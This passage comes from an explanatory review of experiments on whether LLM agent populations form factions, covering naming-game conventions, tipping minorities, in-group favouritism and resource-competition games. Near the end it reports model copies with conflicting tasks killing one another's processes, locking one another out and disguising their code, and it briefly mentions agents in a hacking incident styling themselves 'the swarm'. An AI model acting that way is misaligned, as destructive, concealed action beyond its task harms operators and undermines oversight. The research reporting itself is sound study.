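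These experiments, like Soffer and colleagues', test one agent's reaction to text from others. They show a preference that could help factions form, but they don't include a group in which that could happen. Only Del Giudice and colleagues measured whether a whole network divided.

### Why different behaviour didn't create sides

The models in these studies ran towns differently and took on different roles in a chat, just as they drift to different endpoints in long conversations. But the unlabelled groups in the voting games didn't divide by model.

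The two findings are compatible because a difference in behaviour doesn't determine whom an agent supports. A blunt agent and a polite one can vote for the same leader. To favour its own kind, an agent needs some way to recognise them, and the models in these games seemed to make little use of style for that.

But the games may also have given the models too little to disagree about. No candidate was better than another, so a model's opinions had no bearing on the vote. A network could divide by model if its agents argued about something on which their models lean in different directions, as Grok and Claude Haiku did in Ko and Geiping's debates. Agents on the same model could then vote together because they shared opinions, without feeling any loyalty to the model or knowing that they had it in common.

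The science questions are a partial test of this, since models from one family may make the same mistakes. Unlabelled groups still didn't split by family when they elected a leader. Votes on contested laws would be a better test, and the records of the mixed town in Emergence World may be the closest available substitute.

### Networks that rarely show the model

Very few agents on Moltbook name a model in their bio, and the persona files are private. If the laboratory results carry over, agents there should rarely take sides by underlying model, whatever other groups they form. But a few visible labels might be enough to start a split, since none of the experiments showed labels for only some agents.

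Other easily visible labels could also mark a group, such as an agent's name, its bio, the community it posts in or a token it promotes. Meaningless colours were enough in the laboratory, so the content of the label may not matter much. Agents can also invent their own label. Soffer and colleagues mention an investigation of a 2026 hacking incident in which agents sharing a message board began to call themselves "the swarm".

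But conditions on Moltbook are much less favourable to factions than those in the games. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents had to reach a joint decision, and their prompts repeated everyone's label every round. An agent on Moltbook has no joint decision to make and often gets no reply, and most of the badges it has seen soon drop out of its context.

Soffer and colleagues' experiment is closer to this kind of reading, because the model saw a short list of labelled answers once and then responded. The 9.5-point gap might roughly indicate how much a visible family name could matter in a thread, but with live agents the effect could grow or fade over time. It is also likely to differ between models. None of the three studies of labels and personas tested Claude, which is by far the most common model among the Moltbook agents that name one.

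Moltbook could answer much of this question by showing each agent's model name on a badge in a random half of its threads. If the labels divide agents, they should agree more with others from their own model family in those threads than in the rest. A third set of threads, with randomly coloured badges instead of names, would show whether the name itself matters.

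## Can copies of one model split into groups through interaction?

The mixed groups in the voting games divided along labels that researchers had given them. Copies of one model with identical prompts have no such labels and start with the same leanings, so only chance and their interaction history can make them differ. Most experiments on such copies use simple games, in which researchers can record exactly who agreed with whom. Whether the copies end up in one group or several depends largely on what the game rewards and which copies interact.

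### How identical agents settle on one name

In the naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from the same list without knowing the other's choice. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one model play this game with ten letters as the names. Each agent gained 100 points if the two letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed both players' choices and the result for its last five interactions. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a wider population, so the agents had no reason to aim for general agreement.

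In a simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, the researchers measured how often Llama 3.1 70B picks each letter after different short histories. Its first choice is close to a coin flip. Suppose agents A and B meet, and A picks Q while B picks M. C and D also meet, and both pick M. A and B picked different letters, so each will probably switch to the other's. A picks M next with probability 0.951, and B picks Q with probability 0.995. C and D matched, so each picks M again with probability 0.990.

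In the next round, A meets C and they match on M, while B, now on Q, fails to match D. A and C are almost certain to pick M again. B will probably go back to M (0.848), and D will probably try Q (0.841).

A single mismatch usually leaves the overall balance unchanged, because the two agents just swap letters. A longer memory can tip the balance, since an agent meets the more common letter more often. Suppose that every agent picks the letter its partners used most in its last five interactions. If a share $p$ of agents now use M, the share that will use it once those memories have been replaced is

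$$p'=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

The share rises from 60% to 68%, then 81%, then 95%. A small lead that arose by chance is enough to bring the whole group to the same choice. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, but *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) found that a similar rule predicted the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents well.

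In the game with ten letters, populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents each agreed on one letter by about round 15, and populations of Llama 2 agents took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference on their first move. With Q and M, the bias appeared by the third choice. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M returned to M 85% of the time, but an agent with the mirror-image history returned to Q only 45% of the time. Two groups of copies that never met could therefore settle on the same letter, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they had been in contact.

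### How a minority overturns a convention

Once a population had agreed, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, whatever their partners did. The majority-of-five rule gives a rough idea of what such a committed minority can do. Let $c$ be the committed agents' share of the population and $y$ the share of the other agents that have switched. The share of interactions in which an agent meets the new letter is then

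$$c+(1-c)\,y$$

If 10% of agents are committed, only about 1% of the others ever hold a majority of new letters in memory, and the old convention survives. If 20% are committed, about 6% of the others switch at first, then 10%, then 14%, and eventually all of them do. Under this rule, the tipping point is just under 17%.

Real models varied much more than this. A committed minority of 2% overturned one convention among Llama 3 agents, while a convention among Llama 2 agents held until 67% of the population was committed to the alternative. The letter that agents tended to settle on from a fresh start was also harder to displace. Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the weaker letter even when no agents were committed to the alternative.

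*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports similar variety among twelve models. The tipping point was 20% for two of them and at least 30% for five, compared with 21% to 25% for people. Two other models kept their convention at every minority size tested, and two never formed one. Copies of one model therefore don't always unite, but when they don't, they may be choosing erratically rather than dividing into camps.

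Scripted accounts that post constantly on Moltbook could in principle act as a committed minority. They would have less influence than such a minority has in the game, because agents on Moltbook lose nothing by using a different word from their neighbours.

### Are the agents repeating what they have read?

Agents might converge because their training data included studies in which players converge. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, though fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code cuts an agent's list of names down to the last successful one, which makes repeating it trivial.

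Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this rule is a standard part of the game. They add that repeating a success can delay general agreement, because different pairs succeed with different letters. When they asked the models how many opponents they faced, the models always answered "one". Agents that believe this are unlikely to be steering a whole population towards a known result. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why agents give up an established convention when a minority keeps contradicting it.

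The reply is convincing about the population but less so about the individual agent. A model may well have learned from its training data to repeat what worked and copy a partner after a failure. That would help explain why copies can converge, but it wouldn't determine which letter they settle on or whether the group splits.

*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against the objection about the code. The agents remembered the last 20 labels they had heard and earned no points, and the prompt didn't ask for agreement. Even so, 323 of 324 trials with open-weight models ended in consensus. The prompt did say that two players were repeatedly naming the same thing, so a model could still have recognised the game.

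### What happens when the models start out divided?

Those trials began with the population completely divided by model. Each trial had 24 agents, with eight running on each of three models from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Every agent's memory was filled with copies of a meaningless label assigned to its model, such as "fmhja". At each step, one random agent said a label, and another agent replaced the oldest entry in its memory with that label.

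The division did not last. In all seven model families that Minegishi and colleagues tested, the strongest model's label won most often, and the same was true in contests between two models.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Trials won by the stronger model's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

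Model family seemed to matter less than strength. When Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B played together, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, not far from a third each.

The proposed explanation is that stronger models exaggerate whatever majority their memory contains. With two labels, if one fills a share $m$ of an agent's memory, the agent says it with probability

$$x=m+w\,m(1-m)(2m-1)$$

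where $w$ measures the exaggeration. An agent with $w=0$ and a memory that is 60% one label says that label 60% of the time. For the smallest Gemma model ($w=2.52$) the figure is 72%, and for the largest ($w=3.44$) it is 77%. The largest model's agents therefore keep repeating their own label for longer, and the others hear it more often. Minegishi and colleagues estimated $w$ from the same trials whose outcomes it is supposed to explain, so the good fit isn't an independent test.

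In Ko and Geiping's debates, by contrast, more than three quarters of the distance between models remained after 20 turns. The results probably differ because of where each habit is stored. A label exists only in memory, so it disappears once other labels replace it, whereas a model's debating style comes partly from its parameters, which conversation doesn't change. A mixed network could therefore come to share a vocabulary while its models kept distinct styles.

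### Networks that keep several conventions

Any two agents could meet in these games, so a small group had little chance of keeping its own convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on fixed networks in which each agent could meet only three neighbours. The agents chose among ten letters, and the scoring was the same as in the original game. The experiment covered eight networks and agents that remembered two, five or ten interactions, with 18 runs of each combination.

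Networks with tight local clusters and long paths between distant agents kept more competing conventions than well-mixed ones. With a longer memory, agents settled more slowly in the well-mixed networks but faster in the clustered ones, where settling meant getting stuck in disagreement.

The payoffs show why such a division can be stable. If a share $b$ of an agent's recent partners used a letter, the expected score from choosing it is

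$$100b-50(1-b)=150b-50$$

An agent that links two clusters might have two neighbours that use P and a third, in the other cluster, that uses Q. Choosing P then earns an average of 50 points and choosing Q earns zero, so the agent stays with P even though it fails a third of the time. Its counterpart across the link stays with Q for the same reason. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that agents bridging different parts of a network coordinated less successfully than those in tight neighbourhoods.

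This is the clearest case of copies of one model splitting through interaction alone. The copies had the same prompt and no personas or labels, and a check of 2,000 first choices showed no significant preference for any letter. But the researchers had fixed the links, so tight neighbourhoods existed before the agents had any conventions. The resulting groups were clusters rather than factions, because the agents had no way of knowing that they belonged to a group and scored points for matching outsiders just as they did for matching insiders. A distinctive word could later serve as a visible label for insiders, but the experiment didn't test this.

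### Learning to favour one's own group

A faction also needs its members to favour one another. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents learn to do this from experience. Eight agents received arbitrary group names, such as Blue and Gold, and played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Agents saw a log of who had given what to whom, along with each agent's group.

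Afterwards, each agent made separate decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to the insider minus the number it gives to the outsider. For example, an agent that gives 6 points to the insider, gives 1 to the outsider and keeps 3 has a favouritism score of 5.

Visible group names produced only about 2 points of favouritism without the log of earlier exchanges. Adding the log raised favouritism by roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested. The agents also favoured strangers who had their group's name but didn't appear in the log.

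The group names mattered more when agents couldn't keep any points. Among the models that responded to the names, the median effect in that case was about 6 points. This helps explain how the history forms. Agents lose nothing by giving in the first ten rounds, so they favour their own group because of its name, and the log then shows each group favouring itself.

GPT-6 Astra was an exception. It almost always split its points evenly, so its societies produced an even-handed history and no favouritism. To test whether a different history would change this, Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones. The table shows the resulting favouritism for some of the models.

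| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | The agent's own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

In all 15 OpenAI models, favouritism fell to between 0 and 1.6 points after an even-handed history and became negative after a history in which the agent's own group had favoured the other group. Only the scripted history differed between columns, so neither the underlying model nor the group names can explain these shifts, which are direct evidence that interaction history affects favouritism.

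The model still affects how strongly agents respond. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards insiders.

Chen also argues that the reversal counts against Barrie and Törnberg's objection, because an agent reciting research on group bias wouldn't favour the other side. That seems right, but a script in which everyone behaves the same way for ten rounds may look like an instruction. Histories on a real network would be much less consistent. For some models, the results also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt was in plain prose, the effect of live history on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.77 points to −0.10.

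Agents also considered how individuals had treated them. In another script, the insider had been stingy to the agent and the outsider generous, although both groups generally favoured their own members. Eleven of the 15 models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest favoured the insider. When Chen hid the group names and gave both candidates new aliases, so that agents couldn't connect them to past interactions, favouritism almost disappeared in 14 models.

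Agents were fairly loyal to their groups once the groups had formed. In a version with three groups of unequal wealth, agents received 2,304 free offers to change group. Agents on eight models accepted none, and those on six others accepted at most 10%. But when two members of an agent's own group mistreated it and the rest went along, agents on all 15 models said they identified more with the other group. On 14 of the models, a public reprimand from the rest of the group did more to restore loyalty than an apology from the culprits.

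These groups are closer to factions than any of the clusters in the naming games. Their members favour one another even when this leaves them worse off, and they report a shared identity. But every society had group names from the start, and the log tagged each event with them, so the experiment doesn't show that copies of a model would invent the division. Agents on Moltbook also rarely have such a complete log in their context.

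### Why a crowded bar can divide identical agents

The naming game rewards agents for doing what others do, but the El Farol bar problem often rewards them for doing the opposite, because the bar is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. Mori and Johnson (2026) used this problem in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* to study agents competing for a limited resource, such as computing power. In each round, an agent either requests one unit or holds back. The agents that made requests win if total requests are within capacity, and those that held back win otherwise.

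Take three identical agents and a capacity of one, and suppose each requests with probability $p$. For any one agent, requesting wins if both others hold back, and holding back wins if both others request:

$$P(\text{requesting wins})=(1-p)^2,\qquad P(\text{holding back wins})=p^2$$

At $p=0.5$, requesting and holding back each win a quarter of the time, so no agent has a reason to change. If agent A drifts by chance to requesting 60% of the time, agent B wins with probability $0.4\times0.5=0.2$ by requesting and $0.6\times0.5=0.3$ by holding back. If B learns from this and requests only 40% of the time, requesting becomes the better choice for A, with a 0.3 probability of winning against 0.2 for holding back.

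The difference between A and the other two can keep growing until A always requests the resource and B and C always hold back. This outcome is stable even though B and C lose every round, because a request from either one would overload the resource and that agent would still lose. Accidental differences can become permanent when agents gain by differing, but tend to disappear when agents gain by matching.

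Identical agents don't always split, however. Suppose all three repeat a choice that won and change one that lost. If only A requests in the first round, A wins and the other two lose, so they switch. All three then request in the second round and lose, hold back in the third and lose again, and keep alternating together forever. To split, the copies need some randomness, or memories different enough that they don't all react the same way.

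### Tribes or types of strategy?

Mori and Johnson claim that "tribes" emerge in their version of this game. They ran 43 experiments with three or four agents each, using models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many agents had a short persona prompt describing, for example, a cautious or optimistic character. The researchers then pooled all 154 agents and used an algorithm to sort them into three clusters, based on measures such as how often they made requests and how long they went without success.

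| Cluster | Share of agents | Average share of rounds with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85% |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59% |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20% |

The three clusters are types of strategy rather than factions. Most members of a cluster never played in the same game, and agents couldn't communicate and didn't know who the other players were. The researchers also set the number of clusters in advance, so the algorithm would have returned three from almost any data. Two agents that often request would also have little reason to support each other, since they compete for the same units.

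The clusters partly match the persona prompts. The Opportunistic cluster included 73% of the agents told to be optimistic and 74% of those told to expect trends to continue, while the Conservative cluster included 58% of the cautious agents. Agents in the same game influenced one another's results, so the 154 agents aren't independent cases.

Mori and Johnson don't break the clusters down by model, so it is harder to tell whether the clusters match the underlying models. In one set of runs with four agents on larger models, 19 of 20 agents were Aggressive. The models may not be the reason, because group size, capacity and personas also varied across the 43 experiments.

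That figure also seems inconsistent with the finding that larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds when there were four agents and a capacity of two. An overload requires at least three requests, so the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. If these are the same runs, the 19 agents alone would raise the Aggressive cluster's average contribution above 23%, but the reported average is 20.6%.

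Overload was less common with smaller models (53.8%), and agents deciding by coin flip would cause it in only 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson suggest that models with similar reasoning act alike. The high rates could also arise without coordination if each agent requested too often.

In a follow-up study, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents on six small models form tribes, but the tribes are part of the program. Each agent has a number from 0 to 1 that determines how far it follows its model's forecast of demand. A rule outside the models increases an agent's loyalty to its tribe when the tribe's members do well and moves the agent to a more compatible tribe when that loyalty is low. Johnson acknowledges that it is an open question whether agents would form such groups without this rule.

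The agents typically formed two tribes of three, with one agent left alone. They grouped by the disposition they had been given, not by model family. One tribe contained all three GPT-2 agents, but Johnson had given those agents the three highest starting numbers. The other tribe combined two Pythia models with the smaller OPT model, whose number was close to theirs, and left out the larger OPT model.

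### Copies that act alike and copies that fight

Copies of one model often make the same choice from many options when nothing leads them to differ. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents on one model that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

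Such similarity can be harmful when agents share a resource. In one run, agents trying to get jobs through a limited queue made 2.4 million requests but got only 117 jobs accepted. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. This resembles the three agents in the bar that keep changing their minds in step, in that everyone loses but no group forms.

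Copies can also specialise. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical prompts and a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and came to concentrate on different kinds of flaw, but they did not become rivals.

Copies of one model came into open conflict when their instructions were incompatible. Anthropic placed three copies on separate machines and told each to translate the same program into a different programming language, but didn't tell them about one another. Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down one another's processes, locked one another out and disguised their own code. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

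Sharing a model therefore didn't prevent the copies from fighting, but it did affect how the fight ended. They fought because of the tasks they had been given. Each side had only one copy, but the same experiment with several copies assigned to each language could test whether copies with a common goal would protect one another, and whether they would keep doing so after the conflict ended.
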